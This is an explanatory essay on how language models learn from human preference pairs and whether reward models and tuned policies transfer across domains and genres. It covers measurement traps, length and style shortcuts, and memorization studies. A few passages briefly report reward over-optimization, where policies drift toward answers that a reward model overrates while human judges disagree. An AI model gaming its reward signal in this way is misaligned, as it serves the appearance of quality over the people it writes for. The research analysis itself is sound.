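# Do learned human preferences transfer across domains and genres?

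## How preferences are learned and how transfer is measured

Preference learning trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A reader sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like those marked. This stage comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Comparisons are useful because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to pin down in a single correct answer, though a reader can still compare two attempts.

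Developers collect these choices on a limited set of tasks and rely on the resulting model for other tasks too. A model trained on feedback about summaries of forum posts may later write news summaries, sonnets or advertising copy. The question of transfer is whether the training still helps on these other tasks. The model may carry over a quality criterion, such as accuracy or relevance, or only a surface feature that accompanied quality in the training data, such as length or bold type.

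### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The reader preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which is correct, longer, and more cautious. The label does not record which of these properties led the reader to choose it.

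The usual way to turn such labels into scores goes back to a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a reader preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = exp r(x, A) / (exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

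Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so readers should choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Scores are therefore comparable only between responses to the same prompt. A score of 2.0 for a news summary and 1.0 for a poem does not show which is better, and nobody can measure transfer by comparing average scores in two domains.

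A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Engineers typically take a pretrained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. With the scores above, this loss is 0.31 if the label favours A and 1.31 if it favours B, so the model is penalised more when it disagrees with the label. Liu and colleagues also describe a simple version in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the answer. Training is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Any feature that differs regularly between preferred and rejected answers can therefore receive a weight, whether it is factual accuracy or a surface feature such as the number of bullet points.

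### From scores to behaviour

The model that writes the answers is the policy, and training it on preferences is preference tuning. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two stages. Engineers first fit a reward model to the pairs. The policy then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers that score well. With nothing to hold it back, the policy would drift towards whatever the reward model overrates, so the training objective subtracts a penalty. Each answer earns

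r(x, y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π(y) is the policy's probability of giving answer y to the prompt, π_ref(y) is the same probability before this stage began, and β sets the price of moving away. The average of the log ratio over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, which is why people speak of a KL penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts, set β at 0.05 for their largest policy. At that price an answer that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.12 points of reward.

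The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those in the reward model's training data. Stiennon and colleagues showed why staying close matters by training a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties. The summaries improved at first, but then the labellers' preferences diverged from the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were negatively correlated. All of the policies were summarising Reddit posts, so a policy can leave the region where its reward model is accurate without any change of topic.

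Rafailov and colleagues found a way to drop the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the policy that does best on the penalized objective is the old policy reweighted by reward, π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences. What remains is a loss that mentions no reward model at all:

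loss = −log σ( β log( π(w) / π_ref(w) ) − β log( π(l) / π_ref(l) ) )

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. The quantity β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) is the implicit reward, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer. Suppose β is 0.1. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, their implicit rewards are +0.07 and −0.07, and the formula gives the preferred answer only a 53% chance of being chosen. To reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities has to grow about 22,000-fold. For a hundred-word preferred answer, this happens if each word becomes about 10% more likely while the rejected answer's probability stays the same.

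DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas in RLHF the policy keeps writing new answers and the reward model keeps scoring them.

### What can transfer, and across what kind of change

The source domain is where people gave feedback, and the target domain is where researchers test the result without collecting more feedback. A reward model, which judges answers, transfers if it still ranks answers in the target domain as people there would. A policy, which writes answers, transfers if it writes better ones in the target domain than it did before preference tuning.

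A reward model can transfer to a new genre when the policy trained on it does not, and vice versa. A policy might write clearer prose everywhere because tuning reduced its rambling, even though its reward model cannot distinguish good sonnets from bad ones. A reward model might rank news articles well while its policy still writes them like forum posts. DPO combines the reward model and the policy in one network, but a test still has to use either the network's implicit reward or its writing, and the results can differ.

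Studies use the term "domain shift" for changes that have little in common. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cover two of them in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained models on questions from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and tested them on questions from another, AskCulinary, which mostly changes the topic and keeps the format. They also trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, which is a change of genre because news summaries have their own conventions. Another kind of shift is a change of annotators, where the prompts may stay the same but different people judge the answers, or the same people follow different instructions. The language can also change, which the study did not test because it used only English.

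In practice, these changes happen together. The two Reddit forums' preferences come from their own users, so the judges change along with the topic. When Stiennon and colleagues moved from Reddit to news, they also changed the instructions, asking labellers to care less about fluid sentences and matching the purpose of the original. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, treat each preference dataset as a domain, with its own prompts, answer styles, annotation rules and quirks. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their experiments which of these causes a failure.

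Measuring transfer requires particular care with annotators because their choices define the right answer. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley–Terry model that multiplies the difference between two answers' scores by the annotator's reliability. For two answers one point apart, an annotator with reliability 2 picks the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time, and one with reliability 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. A judge that ranked every such pair perfectly would therefore score 26 points lower in accuracy with the less reliable annotator, even though its rankings were the same. A judge may also score badly because the new annotators hold different values, even if it still matches the old annotators' standard.

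### Four measures and their traps

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which a judge picks the preferred answer. Chance is 50%, and the practical ceiling is well below 100% because people disagree. In the Reddit project of Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The ceiling also depends on the answers being compared. When both summaries came from a model with supervised fine-tuning only, two labellers agreed in about 71% of cases, and the largest reward model tested matched a labeller in 70%. When both came from the model after RLHF, labeller agreement fell to roughly 60%, with a wide margin of error, and the reward model's accuracy fell to 62%. The task was still to summarize Reddit posts, but the answers had presumably become harder to tell apart. A drop in accuracy between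 domains is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree in each.

Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a policy's answer to a reference answer, so it depends on both the judge and the reference. References can be poor. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers rated the reference summaries 5.54 out of 7, lower than the 6.23 they gave the article's first three sentences. The judge is now often another language model, with its own preferences. Karouzos and colleagues used one and checked it against people on the two question forums. It agreed with them 62–80% of the time, while people agreed with each other 69–77% of the time. This supports using the model judge on those forums, but *Style Outweighs Substance*, a study of model judges in alignment benchmarks, found that their preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of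 alignment.

The generalization gap is the score in the source domain minus the score in the target domain. It is simple to compute but easy to misread, because the target task may have been harder before any training. Retained gain corrects for this by dividing the improvement in the target domain by the improvement in the source domain. Figures that Karouzos and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, show how the two measures differ. Reddit is the source domain, news is the target, and all training used Reddit data.

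| Model | Source win rate | Target win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

DPO raised the source win rate by 44.9 points and the target win rate by 42.1, so the retained gain is 94%. Most of the 31.8-point gap between the two win rates after DPO does not reflect a failure to transfer, because the untuned model already had a gap of 29.0 points.

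That figure credits preference tuning with gains that came from supervised fine-tuning. Relative to the fine-tuned model, DPO added 30.3 points in the training domain and 22.0 on news, so 73% of the gain was retained. This is the better baseline for a question about preferences, though it still makes transfer look much stronger than the gap does.

PPO shows the opposite problem. Its gap is negative largely because PPO lowered the source win rate from 59.6 to 44.3, so the gap is not good evidence of excellent transfer. Retained gain doesn't help either. Relative to the untuned model, PPO gained 43.7 points on news and lost 0.7 on Reddit, which gives a meaningless ratio of about −65. Le and colleagues warn that another ratio, common in their field, can take extreme values when its denominator is small. They also report the difference in target-domain accuracy, in points, between a reward model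 and the weaker model that supplied its labels. Retained gain is safest when reported with both of its component gains.

### Two judges that tie at home

None of these measures shows what a judge responds to. Suppose one judge always picks the longer answer, and another picks the answer people consider correct 75% of the time, regardless of length. In the source domain, people prefer the longer answer in 75% of pairs, so both judges have a pairwise accuracy of 75% and no overall score can distinguish them. In the target domain, people prefer the longer answer in only 40% of pairs, so the length judge's accuracy drops to 40% while the correctness judge's stays at 75%.

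Real reward models are more likely to mix criteria. A judge that went by length in a random half of the pairs and by correctness in the rest would also score 75% in the training domain, but 57.5% in the new one. Its preference for correctness would have transferred completely, while its reliance on length would have become harmful. Someone who saw only the two scores might instead conclude that the judge had learned a real standard that transfers poorly.

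The source data alone could have exposed the length judge. In 250 of 1,000 source pairs, the preferred answer is the shorter one. The length judge gets all of these wrong, while the correctness judge gets about 188 right. Another useful check is to measure how well a trivial rule predicts preferences. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, partly to limit the influence of length. In their data, picking the longer summary matched the labellers only 54–57% of the time, so length alone could not have produced a reward model with 70% accuracy.

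### Holding a surface feature constant

Researchers have two ways to separate a surface feature from quality. One is to choose or construct pairs of answers that control for the feature. If both answers are the same length, for example, length can't explain a judge's choice, and if the better answer is shorter, a judge who favours length will tend to pick the worse one. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to make small edits that improved existing summaries, then had their largest reward model compare the versions before and after. When the edits made a summary longer, the reward model preferred the improved version 89% of the time, the same as people. When the edits made it shorter, people still preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, but the reward model did so only 63% or 66% of the time (both figures are reported). The reward model therefore responded to quality but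 was also biased towards longer summaries.

Matching is the cleaner design, but it takes a lot of work and controls only for the features the researcher thought to match. Two answers of equal length can still differ in their headings or in how confident they sound. Closely matched pairs may also be unusual.

The other way is to keep all the pairs, add the surface feature to a regression, and estimate the preference when the feature does not differ. Stiennon and colleagues used a logistic regression to predict which summary was preferred from the policies that wrote the two summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. Setting the log ratio to zero gives a win rate for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the preference for their models by about five percentage points, to roughly 65% for the largest.

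LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) brought the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two models, under the name style control. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula, with a strength for each model in place of a score for each answer:

P(A wins) = σ( strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … )

Each z is a style difference between the two answers, and each γ is the weight voters give it. The regression estimates the models' strengths and these weights together. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum, then normalized, so a 20-token gap counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. In the 2024 data, length had a weight of 0.249, lists 0.031, headers 0.024 and bold type 0.019. Between two equally strong models, one unit of normalized length difference raised the longer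 answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%.

Each weight depends on which other features are in the regression. When length was left out, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 because it absorbed some of the effect of length. The weight for length can likewise absorb the effect of unmeasured quality. LMSYS give the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which makes it both longer and better. In such cases, controlling for length may also remove some of the credit for quality. Using a single length weight for all votes also assumes that readers value length equally in every genre. If readers of one genre like long answers and readers of another dislike them, the weight averages the two preferences and can be near zero.

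Arena, the company that now runs the site, still publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without style control, and the style-control code is public as part of LMArena's *Arena-Rank*. When Arena later added a control for the sentiment of answers, it again cautioned that a positive tone may go along with better answers, and that this can't be ruled out using observational votes.

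## The view that preferences carry general standards

Some researchers expect preferences to transfer because people judge very different answers by much the same standards. Someone choosing between two replies to a mathematics question wants one that is correct, addresses the question and is easy to follow, and would want the same from a news summary or a cover letter. In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) describe human preferences as conveying "domain-agnostic concepts" that a reward model can capture even when the domains differ a lot.

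The view also holds that a capable language model probably already represents whether a passage is accurate or relevant, because pretraining exposes it to corrections, reviews, edits and arguments. Preference pairs then only have to show which of these qualities people reward, and almost any good source of pairs could do that.

If this view is right, the topic of the source data should matter little, and larger models should transfer better because they represent more of the relevant concepts. Surface features should also lose influence as training goes on, since in many pairs the longer or more heavily formatted answer is worse.

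### Early evidence, 2020 to 2022

Stiennon and colleagues found that training a summarizer on preferences about Reddit summaries also improved its summaries of news articles, which labellers rated from 1 to 7. Imitating Reddit summaries had not helped with news. The largest supervised model, trained that way, averaged 4.41, slightly below the 4.60 of a pretrained model of the same size with only example summaries in its prompt. RLHF on Reddit preferences then raised the average to 5.25, close to the 5.40 of a model that had imitated news summaries.

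Some of that gain came from length. The RLHF summaries averaged 175 characters and the supervised ones 127. On news, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rise of 0.38 points for the supervised model and 0.87 for the RLHF model. At those rates, the 48 extra characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points, or roughly a fifth to a half of the 0.84-point improvement.

The reward model raises the same difficulty. On news, it matched a labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, about as often as two labellers matched each other (66.9%). But always picking the longer summary scored 62.4%, so the reward model led this length rule by only about 4 points, compared with about 13 on comparable Reddit pairs. In a smaller comparison against the combined verdict of several labellers, the reward model scored 80% on news and the length rule 57.5%. This suggests the model had learned something about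 news summaries beyond their length, though the test seems to have used only about 40 pairs.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) added a stage of preference training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The model learned from millions of preference pairs taken from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism. They then fine-tuned it on small datasets for seven tasks, including summarization, commonsense reasoning and moral judgement. The extra stage usually improved accuracy, even when the task had little in common with the websites. When they fine-tuned on 500 pairs, only models with more than about a billion parameters benefited, which fits the idea that transfer depends on a capable model.

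All of these tests included fine-tuning on the target task, so the results show that earlier preference training makes new preferences quicker to learn. They do not show that preferences transfer without new feedback, which would be a stronger claim.

The form of the forum data mattered too. Askell and colleagues turned each pair in which A beat B into two separate comparisons. The model had to score A labeled "good" above A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" above B labeled "good". This taught it to sort texts into good and bad without learning a fine-grained ranking. On average, this method did 5 points better than training on the original rankings with 500 target pairs, and 2 points better with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that models had to "unlearn" the forum's ranking before they could learn the new one, and an experiment with synthetic data appeared to confirm this. Models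 should have had little to unlearn if forum votes expressed a universal ranking.

A few months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF version of GPT-3, could answer questions about code and follow instructions in languages other than English, though both made up a tiny minority of its fine-tuning data. They gave a handful of examples, such as a request in French for a story, but they chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. They also noted that the model often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. InstructGPT had learned from human demonstrations before RLHF, so preferences may explain only part of the result.

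Ouyang and colleagues measured transfer between people. Reward models trained on the choices of four groups of labellers predicted those labellers' preferences 72.4% of the time and a fifth group's 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests a shared standard, although OpenAI had selected these labellers with a screening test and given them instructions. InstructGPT's cautious tone also spread to questions that didn't call for it. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that too many factors were involved to predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this hedging arose partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain facts.

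### Training on one forum and testing on everything

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University, tested the view at much larger scale and, in their main experiments, without fine-tuning on the target. They collected posts from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, a network of specialised question-and-answer sites. They paired replies to the same post and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum, and ran further tests on separate parts of Stack Exchange.

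The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. Arena votes are visitors' choices on Chatbot Arena. The verified answers come from five tests in which one response is demonstrably correct and the other is not. RewardBench and RM-Bench are mixed collections that cover chat, safety, and code or reasoning.

| Training data | Arena votes | Verified answers | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
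| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| All of Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Stack Overflow only (programming) | 63.3 | 63.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Other Stack Exchange boards | 62.7 | 62.0 | 85.7 | 72.3 |

A model trained only on votes about mathematics predicted Arena visitors' choices as well as one trained on the whole network. It also beat ArmoRM, an openly available reward model that scored 60.2% on those choices. Wang and colleagues concluded that human preferences are domain-agnostic.

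The results support that conclusion much more strongly for topics than for sources. On Arena votes, models trained on different Stack Exchange boards differ by at most 0.6 points, while those trained on Stack Exchange and Reddit differ by 7.7. The boards share a voting system and fairly strict moderation, so the models may have learned preferences that Stack Exchange users share across topics.

A defender of the view can answer that Reddit and Quora are noisier. When Wang and colleagues used an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model to remove Quora pairs it disagreed with, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench and from 60.2% to 62.2% on Arena votes. But this filter keeps the votes that match another model's judgement, so the improvement may come from that model's standards. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained on pairs the filter would have discarded.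 Accuracy was 37–38% on Arena votes and 16–20% on RewardBench, whereas random noise would have produced scores near 50%. Reversing the trained models' verdicts would give roughly the accuracy obtained from the pairs the filter kept. The researchers concluded that the filter was selecting for the reward model's criteria, and argued against treating the discarded votes as errors.

Reddit votes can also be predictable within a community. *PrefPalette* (2025) trained preference models for individual subreddits and reached 91.6% accuracy on r/AskHistorians. The poor transfer from Reddit as a whole may therefore reflect conflicting standards between communities as well as careless voting.

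### What improved with more data

Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They tracked test loss, the Bradley–Terry penalty for disagreeing with the label, on three kinds of test.

All three models kept improving as the data grew on adversarial tests, where the worse answer reads well but contains a factual error, drifts off topic or leaves something out. Loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by a roughly constant fraction. On objective tests, which covered subjects such as mathematics, code and factual knowledge, the results depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none of them. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two but got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest improved throughout. This pattern would follow from the view if only a capable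 model has the concepts on which the votes depend.

More data did not help models of any size on the three subjective tests that Wang and colleagues used: Arena votes, ratings by trained annotators in a dataset called HelpSteer2, and choices by GPT-4. Loss soon levelled off or rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the one a tenth of its size.

In the largest run, the training loss suddenly dropped after about 12.6 million pairs, while the gradients briefly spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preferences. They may be right, but the drop in loss is not enough to establish what the model had learned.

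They also used the trained models as a starting point for training on ordinary preference datasets. With 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs, the earlier training raised the largest model's accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% on RM-Bench's code questions, but only from 64.8% to 66.7% on Arena votes. With a different dataset of 800,000 pairs, the gains were only 1.3 and 0.8 points. As in the 2021 work, general preference training helped most when target feedback was scarce, and the largest gains were on questions with right answers.

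### Length as a shortcut that fades

The obvious objection is that the models might be learning shortcuts, such as favoring long answers. The best reply comes from Wang and colleagues, who used held-out Stack Exchange pairs to compare how strongly length and formatting correlated with users' votes and with the model's choices. Users tended to prefer longer answers, and the models exaggerated this preference, though generally less so with more data and larger models.

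Early in training, the model's accuracy on held-out pairs was already 82% when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. A judge that always picked the longer answer would have scored 100% and 0%, so even at this stage the model was using other information. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same, while the second rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data.

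A rule that favours longer answers quickly reduces the training loss on most pairs but keeps getting the rest wrong. To reduce the loss further, the model has to find features that explain both groups. Accuracy did not fall on pairs where the longer answer was preferred, so the model had not simply switched to favouring shorter answers.

This shows that a shortcut can weaken without anyone removing it by hand, but only if the source data contain enough counterexamples. On Stack Exchange, length and votes are only weakly correlated. A dataset in which the longer answer nearly always wins would give the model far fewer examples that require it to learn anything beyond length. The pairs in this analysis also came from Stack Exchange, so they show the shortcut weakening only in the source domain. Wang and colleagues measured only length and Markdown formatting, and they acknowledge that emotional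 and cultural preferences are harder to capture.

Wang and colleagues also suggested that style might explain the flat subjective results. If a reward model stops favouring long answers while the people in the test still favour them, its score can fall even as it gets better at judging answers. Controlling for style improved results on Arena votes and GPT-4's choices, and the 72-billion-parameter model generally moved ahead of the 7-billion one. More training data still brought no improvement, which they call an open question. The HelpSteer2 results make the style explanation harder to accept, because they were also flat and controlling for style barely changed them.

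Results can also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues had their reward models pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt, then had language models evaluate the picks on two benchmarks. The chosen answers became shorter as training progressed. On Arena-Hard, whose instructions to the judge mention concision, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose instructions call only for the best output from a human perspective, the largest model's results peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

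### A short list of reasons

Another argument for general standards starts from the reasons behind people's choices. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) used GPT-4o to suggest why visitors to Chatbot Arena might have chosen one answer over another in 18,319 votes, based on the question, both answers and the visitor's choice. The researchers merged the resulting 4,469 distinct labels into 230 categories and kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the data. These covered more than 89% of the original labels. Clarity appeared in 48% of votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29%, conciseness in 15% and innovation in 5%.

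Fifty people then looked at samples of the votes and picked plausible reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" only 8% of the time. Reasons from the same category also did better than random ones, even when both came from votes on the same topic. The categories seem useful across topics, as the general view predicts.

The 89% figure counts how many labels fit into the categories, though Vodrahalli and colleagues describe it as a share of the variation in preferences. A label can fit a category without helping to predict a vote. GPT-4o was prompted to give "stylistic" reasons, and both it and the human raters were guessing at somebody else's motives. The list also includes both thoroughness and conciseness, which often conflict, so knowing that people care about both is not enough to predict which answer they will choose.

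The weight of each reason varies by topic too. Vodrahalli and colleagues found almost no preference for humour or engagement in questions about computer science. Those reasons were more common in the arts and humanities, where accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness all fell below their overall averages. The same reason can also mean different things in different topics. In computer science, "concise" often referred to compact code.

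Changing how much weight readers give each standard can change which answer they prefer. Suppose one answer is a unit more accurate and another is a unit more original. If readers give accuracy a weight of 1.5 and originality 0.5, the first answer leads by one point, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a 73% chance of winning. With the weights swapped, its chance falls to 27%. A reward model could therefore retain every concept relevant to a new genre and still choose badly because it kept the old weights.

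### Correctness and taste

Most of the tests that improve in *WorldPM* reward finding mistakes. The objective tests measure correctness, and the adversarial tests contain deliberate flaws. Users of a mathematics forum presumably vote for correct proofs, so it makes sense that a model trained on their votes becomes better at noticing errors elsewhere. This is useful transfer of one standard, correctness, but it gives little evidence that training on the same votes helps a model recognise a good poem.

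Arena votes are a broader test, but they lean towards technical questions. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' sample, 27% of the votes were on engineering and technology and another 10% on computer science, against 17% on the arts and humanities. A judge that could recognise clear, accurate and thorough answers would do reasonably well there even if it could not judge prose style. The model trained on mathematics was right on 62.9% of Arena votes, only 13 points above chance, and that figure does not separate out the creative questions. WritingPreferenceBench is a more direct test of taste because it compares creative texts while holding errors and length equal.

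*WorldPM* reports one encouraging result on creative writing. Wang and colleagues trained two reward models on Alibaba's internal preference data, one of them after earlier training on Stack Exchange votes, and used each to train a policy. The policy trained with the Stack Exchange version scored 78.1 on an internal creative-writing test, against 73.5 for the other. The difference on code was larger, 64.5 against 56.6. Votes on a technical forum may therefore teach a reward model something that improves stories, perhaps clarity or attention to the prompt. But the internal data may have included creative writing, and a language model judged the test, following the Arena-Hard method, so the gain could partly reflect that model's biases.

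Wang and colleagues expect progress in subjective areas to come from better annotation and from new ways of modelling preferences that go beyond surface features. They do not claim that more forum data will solve the problem.

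## The view that surface features are what carries over

Other researchers think reward models mostly learn the easiest cues that predict people's choices. Length is the usual example. Comparing the lengths of two answers is much easier than checking a proof, because it doesn't require understanding either answer. In the domain where the model was trained, both kinds of cue may help predict the labels. In an unfamiliar domain, the model relies on the easy ones and gives high scores to long, tidy and confident answers, whether or not readers there want them.

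People who hold this view can accept that a reward model learns some quality criteria in the domain it was trained on, but they doubt that those criteria explain much of its judgment in other domains. If they are right, the model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers should systematically favor answers with whatever features accompanied the preferred answers in the source data.

### Why the loss favours cheap cues

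For each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the margin d by which the preferred answer outscores the rejected one, not on why that answer was preferred. The pair's influence on the next training step is proportional to 1 − σ(d), the probability that the model still gives to the rejected answer. Before training, every margin is about zero, so this factor is about 0.5 for every pair.

Suppose readers choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs. Suppose also that in 5% of pairs one answer contains a factual error, and readers always reject that answer. The average initial push on the weight for length is 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.10. The push on the weight for factual errors is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, because most pairs provide no information about errors. The length weight therefore grows four times as fast at first, and the gap is larger if the network must first learn to detect errors.

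In this example, the network learns length first, even though spotting the errors is more valuable. The best weight for length is about 0.41, which gives the longer answer a 60% chance and lowers the average loss only from 0.693 to 0.673. Spotting the errors would eventually lower the loss by about 0.035.

Once the length weight has settled, each pair in which the shorter answer won still has an influence of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for each of the other pairs. These exceptions can push the network towards better criteria, as they seem to have done in *WorldPM*. But the network can also memorise the individual pairs, which lowers the training loss just as well and does not help it judge new ones.

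The loss also falls as the margin grows on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Raising a margin from 1 to 2 cuts the loss on that pair from 0.31 to 0.13. If readers disagree about a pair, a large margin in either direction increases the loss, so the safest way to reduce it is to widen the margins on easy pairs.

Collecting more preference pairs of the same kind may not help. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same preferences at any sample size, so an irrelevant feature can look just like a relevant one.

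### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured which pairs a reward model gets right only because it has trained on them. For a pair with preferred answer w and rejected answer l, they define counterfactual memorization as

CM = E[ P(w over l) | pair in the training data ] − E[ P(w over l) | pair held out ]

Here P is the probability that the reward model gives to the reader's choice, and E is the average over many training runs. If a pair averages 0.95 when it is in the training data and 0.30 when it is not, its CM is 0.65, which means the model has memorized it. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 has the same CM, 0.05, as a pair with averages of 0.15 and 0.10, which the model gets wrong either way. The researchers therefore also analysed the two averages separately.

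They trained the same model on 25 subsets of each dataset, with every pair present in 20 subsets and absent from five. All of one person's pairs went in or out together, so the model could not learn a held-out reader's tastes from that reader's other choices. They used two datasets:

- PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs from roughly 1,400 people, who rated answers from 1 to 100. In the first turn of a conversation the answers came from a pool of 21 models, and in later turns from whichever model had won.
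- The English part of the Community Alignment dataset supplied about 137,000 pairs from roughly 770 people. They picked the best of four answers, all written by one model.

Software then labelled each answer with 84 features. Of these, 28 concern emotion, 23 types of conversational move, 16 behaviours such as complying or refusing, 9 length and complexity, 4 politeness, 3 sycophancy, and 1 how far the answer presents its author as human. Verhoeven and colleagues added what the datasets record about the users, the models and the strength of each preference. A small network learned to predict a pair's two averages from the differences between its answers. In PRISM, it explained 56% of the variation for seen pairs and 52% for unseen pairs. In Community, it explained 63% for seen pairs and 38% for unseen pairs.

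The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to these predictions, measured with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features used to make it.

| Feature group | PRISM, seen | PRISM, unseen | Community, seen | Community, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the reader's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Which model wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
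| Who the reader was | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Complying, refusing and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In PRISM, the more strongly a reader preferred one answer, the better the model did on that pair after training on it. On unseen pairs, strength made almost no difference except at the extremes. The model was memorizing clear-cut choices without learning to recognize new ones. A good judge would apply general rules to the clear cases and memorize only the close ones. Part of the PRISM result may come from the training method, because the loss included preference strength. The Community loss did not, and the same pattern appeared, though strength was estimated more roughly there, from prompts that several people had answered.

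The reward models also learned patterns that came from how the researchers built the datasets. In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which model wrote each answer. Nobody gave the reward model this information, so it must have picked up each model's style. It did much worse on unseen pairs when a reader chose an answer from one of the less popular models. People and reward models broadly agreed about which models were better, so style was a fair guide to quality within PRISM, but it would be no guide in a domain where other models, or people, wrote the answers.

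In Community, where one model wrote everything, the reward models did badly on unseen pairs from readers with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these readers did not differ from the others in their English or topics. But nearly all of them had joined during a second round of recruitment, which apparently affected the data.

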